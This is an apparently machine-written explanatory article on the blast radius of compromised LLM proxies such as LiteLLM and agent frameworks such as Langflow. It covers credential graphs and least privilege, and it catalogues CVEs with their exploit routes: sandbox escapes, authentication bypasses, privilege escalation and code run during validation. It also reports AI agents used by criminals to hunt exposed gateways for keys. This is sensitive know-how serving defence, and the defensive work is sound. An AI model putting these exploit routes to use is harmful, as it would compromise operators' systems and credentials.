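# Blast radius of a compromised LLM proxy or agent framework

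## What is an LLM proxy, and what does "blast radius" mean?

An LLM proxy, or AI gateway, is a server that sits between applications and the companies that run large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Applications send their requests to the proxy, which forwards them to a model provider along with a secret called a provider key that identifies the account to bill. The proxy holds this key so the applications don't have to. Companies use proxies to switch models without rewriting software and to see in one place who is spending what, but a proxy also puts many secrets on one machine.

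The *blast radius* of a break-in is everything an attacker can read, change or spend after taking over one component. For an LLM proxy, it includes the provider keys and can extend to databases, cloud accounts and payment services. The term also applies to agent frameworks such as Langflow, which people use to build and run programs in which a language model chooses and calls tools. Model servers, which load a model and answer requests to run it, have a blast radius too.

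### One request through a proxy

LiteLLM, an open-source proxy, is a convenient example because its documentation specifies where each secret goes. Suppose a company's help-desk application needs a summary of a customer's email.

The application runs on one of the company's own servers. Its request includes a virtual key, which the proxy issued to it in place of a provider key. The application typically keeps the virtual key in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Developers put secrets there to keep them out of source code.

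The proxy now has to check whether the virtual key is valid, which requires a credential of its own. LiteLLM stores virtual keys in a Postgres database, and its *Virtual Keys* page tells operators to put the database's address, user name and password in one environment variable on the proxy. The key's record can list the models it may call, a budget and rate limits.

Next the proxy picks the provider key for the requested model. An operator can supply provider keys as environment variables, which any code running inside the proxy can read as plain text. Or the operator can paste them into the administrator's web page, and the proxy then encrypts them with another secret, the salt key, and stores them in the database. In LiteLLM's *Quickstart*, the operator writes the salt key to a settings file, which supplies it to the proxy at start-up.

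The provider checks the provider key, runs the model on its own hardware, charges the key's account and sends the answer to the proxy. The proxy records the cost and, as LiteLLM describes it, returns the answer to the application in the format of OpenAI's interface.

The application never receives the provider key, which improves security. If the administrator has set limits, someone who steals the application's virtual key can use only certain models, up to a certain budget.

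The master key was not involved in any of this, but it is in the same settings file as the salt key. It gives full administrative control of the proxy, and by default it is also the password to the administrator's web page. Small installations may run without a database, in which case LiteLLM cannot issue virtual keys and every application has to use the master key, which has no budget of its own. If an operator sets a $100 spending cap in that configuration, the proxy logs one warning at start-up but keeps accepting requests after spending passes $100.

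### An agent that issues a refund

The table follows an agent as it handles a customer's complaint that a parcel never arrived. The setup is typical but made up for illustration. In the table, a service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

| What happens | Program that runs | Credential it uses | Where the credential sits |
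|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the complaint and a list of available tools to the model | Agent program | Virtual key | Agent's environment variables |
| The proxy passes this on, and the model replies with a request to look up the order | LLM proxy | Provider key | Proxy's environment variables or database |
| The agent queries the orders database | Agent program | Service account's password | Agent's environment variables |
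| The agent sends the result to the model, which replies with a request for a $40 refund | Agent program, then LLM proxy | Virtual key, then provider key | As above |
| The agent passes the refund request to an MCP server | Agent program | Access token for the MCP server | Agent's configuration |
| The MCP server tells the payment service to pay | MCP server | Payment service's key | MCP server's environment variables |

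The model holds none of these credentials. It produces text that names a tool and fills in some values, and ordinary code in the agent framework turns that text into a database query or a refund. An attacker who can run code on the agent's machine can therefore query the database directly with the same password, without having to trick the model.

The MCP server holds the payment key, so an attacker on the agent's machine cannot read it. But the attacker can still request refunds from the server just as the agent does, and the server will use the key to issue them, within whatever limits it enforces.

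### Proxies, frameworks and model servers

The quickest way to tell these products apart is by what each needs credentials for. A proxy needs them to call other companies' models, and an agent program needs them to act on databases, files and outside services. A model server runs the model itself, so it has no provider to pay. It may still hold credentials for the storage it loads models from, and it usually runs on expensive hardware.

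How much an agent can access depends heavily on who set it up. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that with library frameworks, the developer writes the surrounding application and decides what privileges it has. Ready-made agents that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, run with all the privileges of the user who starts them. Every part of such an agent, from the code that reads the model's reply to the code that runs a shell command, has those same privileges, so nothing inside the agent limits the damage from a fault in one part.

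Products also take on functions outside their original category. This section introduced LiteLLM as a proxy, but the same server can also connect agents to MCP servers and to other agents, using the same virtual keys. *Breaking LiteLLM*, Obsidian Security's account of several flaws in the software, notes that a server used this way holds access tokens for business software and internal tools as well as the provider keys. A proxy installed two years ago may now have a much larger blast radius if the company has since turned on the new features.

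### How security people label flaws

The worst common outcome of a flaw in any of these programs is remote code execution (RCE), which lets an attacker elsewhere on a network run commands of their choice on a machine. On a proxy, those commands generally run with the proxy's privileges.

A publicly disclosed flaw usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made of a year and a serial number, so that people can refer to it unambiguously. A CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10. Obsidian Security described three LiteLLM flaws, including CVE-2026-47101, that together let an ordinary user of the proxy achieve RCE, and it rated the combination 9.9. The KEV catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains, lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, but a flaw that isn't listed may still have been exploited.

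None of these labels measures blast radius. The CVSS base score describes the flaw in general, so it is the same for a test proxy with one nearly empty account behind it and for a proxy that serves a whole bank.

### Blast radius as reachability in a graph

One can measure blast radius by drawing a graph whose nodes are components and resources, such as machines, databases, keys and accounts. An arrow, or edge, from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can make some use of the second. A component's blast radius is everything reachable from it by following the arrows, in any number of steps.

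The idea is older than LLMs. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, drew such graphs for an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines. In their example, Alice logs in to her desktop computer and belongs to a project group that administers a test machine, so anyone who takes over the desktop can also take over the test machine. Removing Alice from the group removes that path. They found that an attacker who took over almost any machine in the real organization could go on to take over many others, and that the changes their system proposed cut the number of machines that could start a large-scale spread by 96%. These results come from analyzing the organization's actual settings and log-ins, not from an attack, and the researchers knew of no such attack inside a large company at the time.

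Their arrows stand for full control. A weaker arrow is more useful for proxies and agents, because a database password lets someone use a database without controlling the machine it runs on, and the MCP server above lets a caller issue refunds without revealing its key.

Here is a proxy with five nodes, in which one provider key (A) is stored in an environment variable and another (B) is stored encrypted in the database. The weights are invented and represent how much damage an attacker could do with each node.

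| Node | How an attacker on the proxy reaches it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Starting point | 1 |
| Account at provider A | Provider key A, in the proxy's environment variables | 2 |
| Proxy's database | Database password, in the proxy's environment variables | 3 |
| Provider key B | Encrypted entry in the database, which the salt key opens | 0 |
| Account at provider B | Provider key B | 5 |

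The attacker steals the database password from the proxy, uses it to read the encrypted entry, decrypts it with the salt key and spends from the account at provider B. This compromises all five nodes, for a total weight of 11. An administrator who checked the proxy's environment variables and counted only what each secret opens directly would have gotten a total of 6, because provider key B is not among those variables.

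An attacker who finds only the database password, perhaps in an old backup, can reach the database (3) but gets only an encrypted string. The arrow from the database to provider key B exists only for someone who also has the salt key, and a simple graph can't show that both are necessary. We have to either fix the starting point first, as here, or add a node for the combination. LiteLLM's standard setup gives the running proxy both secrets, so an attacker with RCE on the proxy gets both.

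Adding up weights in this way follows Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*. In their notation the impact of compromising *x* is

BR(*x*) = Σ *w*(*v*), summed over every service *v* reachable from *x*.

Other writers use the phrase a little differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization for LLM agents, describes approaches that count every resource a subject can access in a permission graph, and a method that counts only the resources over which an agent perceives it has authority. The second count could be far too low after RCE, because the blast radius then depends on what the machine can actually reach. Microsoft's security products use "blast radius" for the paths from a compromised entity to critical assets, which leaves out the many less critical ones.

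The likelihood of a break-in is separate from its blast radius. Taipale and Lainio assign each possible starting point a probability *p*(*x*) and compute the expected damage as the sum of *p*(*x*) × BR(*x*). If the proxy above has a 2% chance of compromise in a given year, it contributes 0.02 × 11 = 0.22. A software update that halves the chance reduces this to 0.11, but the blast radius is still 11. The sum slightly overestimates the expected damage because it counts a resource once for every starting point that leads to it. For example, if two independent events with probabilities of 2% and 3% would each expose the account at provider B, adding them gives 5%, but the chance that at least one happens is 4.94%.

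The user must supply the probabilities, and nobody has good ones for a proxy. The model also leaves out tampered software packages and any movement between machines that does not depend on credentials. For example, it has no arrow for the trust an agent places in the answers a proxy sends it, which Obsidian Security considers the most consequential thing an attacker on a proxy gains. So the formula is best treated as a way to make people write down what leads to what, and its total covers only the links they list.

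Blast radius also differs from attack surface, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Moving a proxy off the public internet shrinks its attack surface without changing its blast radius. Deleting a provider key that no application uses any more shrinks only the blast radius.

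### Least privilege and ambient authority

The standard advice for keeping a blast radius small dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, least privilege, asks that every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). Their first reason was that this limits the damage from "an accident or error". They added that it leaves fewer programs to check when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

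Their glossary defines *domain* as the set of objects that a user or program can access directly at a given moment. In the graph, these objects are one step from the starting node. Blast radius includes everything reachable in any number of steps, so a program can have a small domain and a large blast radius if one of the few things it can access is a database of other programs' keys.

Least privilege is hard to apply because programs get much of their access without asking for it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to doors that have no keys and open depending on who walks up to them. When a program on a Unix computer opens a file, for instance, it presents no credential. The system allows or refuses access based on the account the program runs under.

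In practice, ambient authority is access that a program has merely because of where it runs. A modern version is workload identity, in which a cloud platform gives a running program an identity that it can use to obtain short-lived credentials. Keys in environment variables fit the 2003 definition less neatly, since a program does select a particular key and present it. The difference hardly matters for an attacker with RCE, whose code runs in the same place as the program and can read the same keys.

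Miller and colleagues argue that least privilege requires giving each running piece of software its own set of rights, whereas ordinary systems grant rights to whole user accounts. If fifty teams share a proxy that runs as a single program, it needs every provider key that any of those teams needs. Applying least privilege to the proxy as a whole would therefore remove none of those keys. To reduce the blast radius, the company would have to divide the job among several proxies or put tighter limits on what each key can do.

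## How have attackers got code running on LLM proxies?

Most of the public evidence about break-ins on LLM proxies concerns LiteLLM. At least five security companies reported flaws in it in 2026, and attackers have used some of these flaws. Each flaw can be reached through an endpoint, an address on the server that performs one function, such as creating a virtual key. The RCE flaws described here are all in features that LiteLLM gained later, such as filters, tool connections and prompt templates, rather than in its original function of forwarding requests to models.

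Much of the evidence about attackers comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that security companies put online to record attacks. Honeypots show what attackers try, but not how often they succeed against real companies.

### Python submitted by administrators

LiteLLM administrators can write guardrails, which are checks that run on each request, for instance to block credit card numbers. A guardrail can be a short Python program that the proxy runs in a sandbox. The sandbox was meant to limit these programs to a few harmless functions, but code could escape it.

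CVE-2026-40217 covers two ways to escape LiteLLM's restrictions on guardrail code. The endpoint for testing a guardrail searched the submitted program for forbidden terms. The security company X41 D-Sec got past the search with a program that rewrote itself while running, so the forbidden terms never appeared in its text. The endpoint for saving a guardrail had no such search, but the developers had given Python a list of permitted functions. Obsidian Security points out that when such a list doesn't mention Python's built-in functions, Python adds all of them, including functions that open files and load any other module.

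The cloud security company Wiz also reported RCE through guardrails (CVE-2026-59821). *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes tests in which Wiz's commands ran as root, the account with full control, inside the proxy's container. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), LiteLLM scores the flaw 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker needs a highly privileged account.

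Wiz and LiteLLM agree about what the software did but disagree about how much an administrator should be able to do. LiteLLM treats administrators as trusted, and they can run commands on the machine in other ways too. Even in version 1.88.0, which fixes all of Obsidian's findings, an administrator can register an MCP server that the proxy starts as a local program. Obsidian calls this a trade-off rather than a bug, and advises companies to treat the administrator role as access to the machine. The low score is therefore reasonable for a proxy with a strong master key, but if the key is easy to guess, anyone on the internet can be an administrator.

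### Previews that run commands

LiteLLM can run an MCP server as a program on the proxy's machine, starting it with a command from the server's settings. Two endpoints that let users test those settings before saving them ran whatever command the user supplied (CVE-2026-42271). Any user with a valid key could therefore run commands with all the proxy's privileges.

Attackers have used this flaw. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers submitting a fake MCP server to honeypots. The server's command downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner, then returned the reply a genuine MCP server would give, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted its installation folder while the miner kept running in memory, which left investigators little to find on the disk.

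CVE-2026-42203 is in another preview, which lets users test prompt templates. A prompt template is text with blanks that LiteLLM fills in, and the template language can also evaluate expressions. LiteLLM processed the test templates without a sandbox, so a logged-in user could write one that ran code inside the proxy. runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* (2026) lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected by both flaws.

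LiteLLM had this problem in three previews, including the guardrail test. Previewing code still requires running it, but the developers protected these endpoints less than the ones that make lasting changes, perhaps because a preview doesn't save anything.

### Settings that any user could change

The endpoint for changing the proxy's configuration checked that the caller was logged in, but not that they were an administrator (CVE-2026-35029). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), a user could register their own Python code as a handler for certain requests, which gave them RCE. They could also replace the administrator's user name and password. The company logo setting accepted the location of any file on the server, so an attacker could make the proxy serve its own secrets file as the logo.

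Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reproduced the file theft and the account takeover on LiteLLM 1.74.0, starting from an account meant to be read-only. The advisory lists every version before 1.83.0 as affected, but Zenity found that 1.81.0 already rejected the request.

Zenity's honeypots recorded the first attempts on this endpoint on April 7, 2026, the day after the flaw became public. Between February and June they logged about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative endpoints from 73 internet addresses, about 1,000 of them to the configuration endpoint. Nearly all the requests carried either no key or a well-known default key. The attackers apparently assumed that the proxy had no real master key. Zenity saw no attacker using an ordinary user's key, although the flaw benefits exactly those users. On a proxy that still accepts a default master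 key, adding the missing check doesn't stop an attacker who uses that key, because the key already makes them an administrator.

### From ordinary user to administrator

Obsidian's combination of flaws starts with a default user, who can call models and create virtual keys for personal use. A virtual key can carry a list of the endpoints it may call. This list is meant to limit a help-desk application's key, for example, to sending questions to models.

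LiteLLM checked each key's list of allowed endpoints in two places. One check correctly rejected requests to endpoints that were not on the list. The other checked whether the user's role allowed the request, but if it did not, the check still allowed the request when the endpoint was on the list. Users could put anything in the list when they created a key, so a default user could list every endpoint and use the key to reach the administrators' functions (CVE-2026-47101).

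Those functions could still have rejected the request, but some of them relied on the earlier role check to block ordinary users. One was the endpoint for saving guardrails, which led directly to RCE. Another was the endpoint for updating a user's record. It checked that users were editing their own record but didn't check which fields they changed, so a user could change their own role to administrator (CVE-2026-47102). Administrators of a single organization within the proxy could do this without creating a special key, because their role already allowed them to call that endpoint.

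Obsidian reported all this to LiteLLM on February 19, 2026. Five days later LiteLLM's developers merged an administrator check for guardrails, which closed the direct route. The user could still create the key, become an administrator and then submit a guardrail that escaped the sandbox. On April 1, after six weeks without a reply, Obsidian followed up. The developers then needed three changes to fix the list, because several endpoints could write to it. The first release with every fix, 1.83.14-stable, came out on April 25.

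This was a demonstration by researchers, but it means the blast-radius graph for an unpatched proxy needs an arrow from every ordinary user's key to the proxy itself. Someone who stole a key with a $100 budget could take over the machine and get all the provider keys on it.

### Attacks that need no account

Exploiting CVE-2026-42271, the flaw in the MCP test endpoints, requires a key. Attackers got around this by combining it with CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, the web framework underneath LiteLLM. Starlette did not properly validate the Host header, which names the server a web request is for, so a request with a false value could get past LiteLLM's login check. Together the two flaws allowed RCE without an account. Wiz notes that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that use this combination.

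In LiteLLM's own, narrower account, *Fixed in 1.84.0+*, Dholakia, Jaffer and Jiang write that the Host-header bypass could open protected management endpoints when the proxy accepted requests with an arbitrary Host header, but only in deployments that met three specific conditions. LiteLLM fixed the bypass in version 1.84.0 and added further hardening in 1.84.3, 1.85.2, 1.86.2 and a patch for the older 1.83.10 line.

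CVE-2026-59822 is an authentication bypass in LiteLLM's own code. The proxy's MCP endpoint accepts LiteLLM keys. It also accepts access tokens from services such as GitHub, which it is supposed to pass on for the service to check. The code treated any text that was not a valid LiteLLM key as an outside service's token and gave the caller an empty identity with no restrictions.

The caller could then use the tools on every MCP server that the administrator had opened to all users. If one of those tools queried a database, the caller could query it too. Shriki notes that LiteLLM's documentation recommends this setting for "internal knowledge bases" and other low-risk uses, but an internal knowledge base is low-risk only if outsiders cannot reach it. The bypass does not by itself run code on the proxy, but it can let the caller run code elsewhere if one of the tools runs commands. Wiz confirmed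 that the bypass worked on hundreds of public proxies, and its honeypots recorded attackers trying it.

STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes four more ways to break into LiteLLM, including one that exploits a similar mistake. Operators can set the proxy to keep answering when its database is unavailable, so that an outage does not stop every application. With that setting on, version 1.82.3 treated any error from its database software as an outage and gave the request an administrator's identity. An attacker who could provoke such an error could therefore become an administrator without a key. In both cases, the code let a request through after a check failed. Refusing the request is safer, although some legitimate requests will then fail too.

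The code that checks virtual keys also had a SQL injection flaw (CVE-2026-42208). An attacker without a valid key could put database commands in the key text to read, and possibly change, the credentials stored in the database. runZero warns that attackers can chain this with the preview flaws to run their own code on the server, although research on one such chain found that it works only after the server has handled some legitimate traffic.

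### How many proxies had no real master key?

In February 2026, Wiz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 3,074 LiteLLM proxies. It tested whether they accepted the example master key from LiteLLM's setup guide, and 294 (9.6%) did.

Of these proxies, 191 (6.2% of the total) had no master key and would have accepted any key or none. The other 103 (3.4%) still had the example value. Setting a master key also turns authentication on, so before version 1.82.0-stable, a proxy that started without one gave every caller full administrative rights. On all 294 proxies, anyone could therefore exploit flaws that officially require an administrator's account.

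Wiz published the figure in September, seven months after the scan, and there is no current equivalent. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz believes most are honeypots or test systems, so the counts are not comparable, as The Hacker News explains. Some of the 3,074 could also have been decoys. The 9.6% applies only to proxies that Shodan could detect, and those on private networks may be configured better or worse.

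LiteLLM's security policy lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing master key, as "explicitly not in scope". On September 9 the setup guide still contained the example key, above a comment telling operators to replace it. About one public proxy in thirty had kept the example key anyway. The software could prevent this mistake by refusing to start with that key.

### Break-ins on real proxies, and the fixes

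Two accounts from the summer of 2026 concern working systems, not honeypots. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines compromises of three AI systems, one of them a LiteLLM proxy. The attackers ran Python programs on the proxy that installed further software, collected secrets from the running process, copied data from its database, and installed a cryptocurrency miner. They also took steps to keep their access. Microsoft judges that they "likely" got in by exploiting the exposed proxy. Gurucul's summary of the report (2026) names CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710 among the vulnerabilities involved, which together allow RCE without an account.

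The other account comes from the security company Darktrace. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes how intruders mined cryptocurrency on a machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy" that had permission to use Amazon's model service. Mining is fairly easy to notice because it uses so much computing power, so these cases may be the easiest to catch. An intruder who only copied the provider keys would leave fewer signs.

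The table collects the dates and fixes for LiteLLM's own flaws. All dates are in 2026.

| Flaw | Disclosure | Release with the fix | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-59821, guardrail code | Wiz's account, September 9 | 1.82.0-stable | Researchers' demonstration |
| CVE-2026-35029, configuration endpoint | Public April 6 | 1.83.0 | Attempts on honeypots from April 7 |
| CVE-2026-42208, key check | Advisory in April | 1.83.7-stable | Active exploitation noted May 8 |
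| CVE-2026-42203, prompt templates | Advisory in April | 1.83.7-stable | None noted by runZero |
| CVE-2026-42271, MCP test endpoints | Advisory in April | 1.83.7-stable | Active exploitation noted June 8; in the KEV catalog since June |
| CVE-2026-40217, guardrail sandbox | Reported February 19, public April 10 | 1.83.10-stable, April 22 | Researchers' demonstration |
| CVE-2026-47101 and CVE-2026-47102, user to administrator | Reported February 19 | 1.83.14-stable, April 25 | Researchers' demonstration |
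| CVE-2026-59822, MCP login | Wiz's account, September 9 | 1.84.0 | Attempts on honeypots; in the KEV catalog by September 9 |

The version that fixes CVE-2026-59822 comes from eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. An operator who stopped updating at 1.83.14 in April, thinking the problem was fixed, would have missed both that fix and the Host header fix.

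In October, the security company Check Point described two flaws that could let any user take over a LiteLLM proxy. CVE-2026-35029 had been public for six months. CVE-2026-59823 lets an attacker redirect the proxy's outgoing requests and so expose its provider keys. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that versions 1.83.9 and later fix both flaws, so operators who had kept up with releases since the spring did not need a new update.

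### AI agents that search for exposed proxies

Attackers were scanning for badly configured proxies before most of these flaws became public. The security company GreyNoise logged 91,000 attack sessions against decoy AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Some attackers were testing whether proxies would give them access to commercial models.

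By the fall of 2026, attackers had automated more of the work. On November 13, Amazon published a report by its security executive, CJ Moses, about criminals who used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests. Testers normally get the system owner's permission first, but these criminals did not.

Amazon learned about the campaigns from honeypots that posed as language model servers from October 3 to November 5. The attackers' agents used the honeypots as their own model, and so sent Amazon their instructions, tool-use history and recorded findings. The records covered hundreds of targets. In one campaign, the agents looked for AI applications on the internet, took the provider keys stored in them, tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the models that ran the search.

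Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes how the agents searched for targets and graded what they found. Besides scanning services, they searched code repositories, software packages and Telegram channels. A lead was level 1, a working key was level 2, and level 3 required a measurable payoff, such as readable data or a balance to spend. The agents treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value.

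The agents' targets included LiteLLM, four other proxies or key-reselling tools (One API, New API, Veloera and Sub2API), agent frameworks and chat applications. Many of their methods were simple, such as looking for installations with unfinished setup, management pages without a login, and default passwords, including LiteLLM's example master key. They also used known flaws in Langflow and RAGFlow. An attacker who can log in to a proxy as its administrator can run up charges on its provider keys without running code on the machine.

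Amazon's evidence comes from the attackers' own working records, so it is good evidence of their intentions and methods. It is weaker evidence of damage because, as Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out, none of it comes from a victim's investigation.

In the newest figures, published on December 3, Amazon's honeypots recorded a rise of about 800% in attempts against AI systems over six months, according to Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*. These were attempts on decoys, so the figure does not show that successful break-ins rose as much. In one case, an AI agent attacked a decoy MCP server and performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes with almost no human help. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent picked out the tool that offered cloud credentials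 within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions, and had tried the credentials within ten seconds. Revoking a stolen key by hand would be far too slow against an attacker like this.

### Other proxies, and why LiteLLM stands out

Other proxies have comparable flaws. The agents in Amazon's report also got past the login on proxies in the One API family by adding a particular header to a request. Digital Matters reported in mid-November that nobody had yet named a version that fixes this flaw, so an operator's best protection is to keep such a proxy off the public internet. According to Wiz, the mistake behind CVE-2026-42271 can occur in any tool that tests an MCP server's settings by running the command they contain.

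LiteLLM still has far more published flaws in this account than any other proxy, partly because so many companies use it. Wiz finds it in about a third of cloud environments. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that when an attacker released a malicious version in October 2026, users and automated systems downloaded it about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. A flaw in such a common program is more useful to attackers, and finding one brings a researcher more attention.

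It has also had closer scrutiny, because its code is open and researchers can examine it in ways they can't examine a closed commercial proxy. X41 and Obsidian independently found faults in the same guardrail feature. AI tools have made reading the code less work. Wiz's researchers used one, Claude Code, to look for features that run what users submit.

Several of LiteLLM's flaws are missing permission checks, a mistake developers have known how to prevent for decades. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck, whom Palmer quotes, called Check Point's findings "familiar application security failures". But the flaw counts don't show that LiteLLM is worse than its competitors, because they don't come from the same people examining several proxies with equal effort. Wide use and close scrutiny are enough to explain why LiteLLM's list is so long, and a proxy with no published flaws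 may simply not have been examined.

The risk of code execution probably depends more on how many features a proxy has than on which product it is. LiteLLM's RCE flaws were in guardrails, MCP connections, prompt templates and configuration. A proxy that only forwards requests has fewer places for such mistakes. A company that needs none of these features could choose a simpler proxy, or block access to the endpoints it doesn't use.

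## How have attackers got code running on agent frameworks and model servers?

LiteLLM gained its code-running features late, but running users' code is much of what an agent framework does. Langflow, an open-source framework now owned by IBM, lets people build an agent by connecting components on a screen. One component might hold a prompt and another might search a database. Each component has Python code that users can edit. When someone runs a set of connected components, called a *flow*, the Langflow server runs each component's code.

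According to Langflow's *Security* page, this code has full access to the server's process, files and network, and Langflow does not isolate users on the same server from one another. Anyone who can edit a flow can therefore already run commands on the machine. The login is the main barrier between an outsider and remote code execution, and most of Langflow's worst flaws let attackers bypass it.

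Some reported flaws may not be flaws if the attacker has to log in first. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, doubted several reports from 2024, including CVE-2024-37014, because they seemed to assume a server without a login or an attacker who already had an account. But VulnCheck, which tracks exploitation, added CVE-2024-37014 to its list of exploited flaws in August 2026.

### Why checking a component could run it

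Langflow has an endpoint that checks a component's code for errors. Before version 1.3.0, it did not require a login (CVE-2025-3248). It checked the code by picking out the import statements and function definitions, then executing the definitions.

That can be harmful because Python runs some parts of a function definition immediately, even though it does not run the body until something calls the function. For example, if a function has an argument called `date` whose default value is the result of calling `today()`, Python calls `today()` as soon as it executes the definition, even if nobody ever uses the function. Python also runs decorators at that point, which are expressions placed above a function to change how it behaves.

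Sunkavally, of the security company Horizon3, achieved remote code execution by putting code in a decorator, and another researcher did so by putting it in a default value. An attacker could use the error messages the endpoint returned to read the server's environment variables, including the administrator's user name and password.

Version 1.3.0, released on March 31, 2025, required a login to use the endpoint, but the endpoint still executed definitions. Any logged-in user could run code anyway, so the remaining risk may have seemed small.

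### A login that asked for nothing

The 2025 fix relied on requiring a login, but Langflow logged people in automatically by default. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) describes the resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-9198. The auto-login endpoint issued an administrator's access token to anyone on the network who requested one. The attacker could then use that token at the validation endpoint, which still executed decorators and default values. The attack worked on default installations of versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 that the attacker could reach.

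IBM announced the fix, version 1.10.1, on July 2, 2026. That version also fixed CVE-2026-7873, another code injection flaw in the validation endpoint, according to AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-7873)*.

The Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, had published two other flaws in this endpoint in January, both without a fix. Its *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes CVE-2026-0768, in which the endpoint executed submitted code without proper checks. CVE-2026-0770 involves a second value sent to the same endpoint, `exec_globals`. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-0770 (GCVE-0-2026-0770)* (2026) lists version 1.4.2 as affected.

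Neither flaw required an account, even though version 1.3.0 had added a login to the endpoint. Auto-login is the likely reason.

It is unclear whether CVE-2026-0768 has been fixed. SecurityWeek lists versions up to 1.4.2 as affected, but that may only be the newest version the researchers tested. IBM's July bulletin covers the same endpoint but does not mention CVE-2026-0768. Version 1.10.1 may well block the attack because the flaws are so similar, but an operator who needs certainty should block all outside access to the endpoint.

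### Flows open to the public

The owner of a flow can share it through a link, and anyone with the link can run it without logging in. The server was supposed to run only the owner's flow, but the endpoint that built public flows also accepted flow data from the visitor, including Python code, and ran it (CVE-2026-33017). Requiring a login could not fix this, because the feature exists for people without accounts. OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version.

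The fix was incomplete. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) describes the same endpoint accepting a visitor's code in versions before 1.9.2. IBM later disclosed CVE-2026-19286, in a feature that lets outside agents call a Langflow agent. The other public endpoints checked that a flow could not execute code, but this feature's endpoint skipped the check.

Attackers could also get secrets from public flows without running code. Until Langflow 1.11.0, a request to read a public flow returned the provider keys, cloud credentials and database passwords stored in it (CVE-2026-9131), according to IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation*.

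### How soon the attacks came

The Langflow vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 became public at 20:05 UTC on March 17, 2026. Sysdig's *How attackers compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours* (2026) dates the first attempt to exploit it to 16:04 the next day. No exploit code was public yet, but the advisory named the vulnerable endpoint and explained how attackers could inject code, which was enough for them to write their own exploit.

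The machines in Sysdig's account were honeypots, despite the title, and the company set them up within hours of the advisory. Attackers could have reached other servers sooner. Sysdig says the median organization takes about 20 days to install a patch, so an attack within a day would come before most organizations had patched.

The table gives the dates for the five flaws. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, is the source of the dates from both CISA's KEV catalog and VulnCheck's separate list of exploited vulnerabilities.

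| Flaw | Where submitted code ran | Public | VulnCheck's list | KEV catalog | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Validation endpoint without a login | April 7, 2025 | April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Validation endpoint | January 9, 2026 | February 14, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | 1.4.2 affected; fixed version unclear |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Validation endpoint | January 9, 2026 | Not listed by August 11, 2026; attacked later | Not listed by August 11, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
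| CVE-2026-33017 | Public flow endpoint | March 17, 2026 | March 19, 2026 | March 25, 2026 | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Validation endpoint, after auto-login | July 2, 2026 | August 4, 2026 | August 4, 2026 | 1.10.1 |

A company that waits for a KEV entry before patching can wait a long time. CISA added CVE-2026-0770 five months after VulnCheck did, and had not added six of the twelve Langflow flaws on VulnCheck's list. VulnCheck can also be late. It listed a file-upload flaw, CVE-2026-5027, on June 8, but an attacker who used that flaw had opened a command session on one of VulnCheck's honeypots on May 20.

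### What the attackers did

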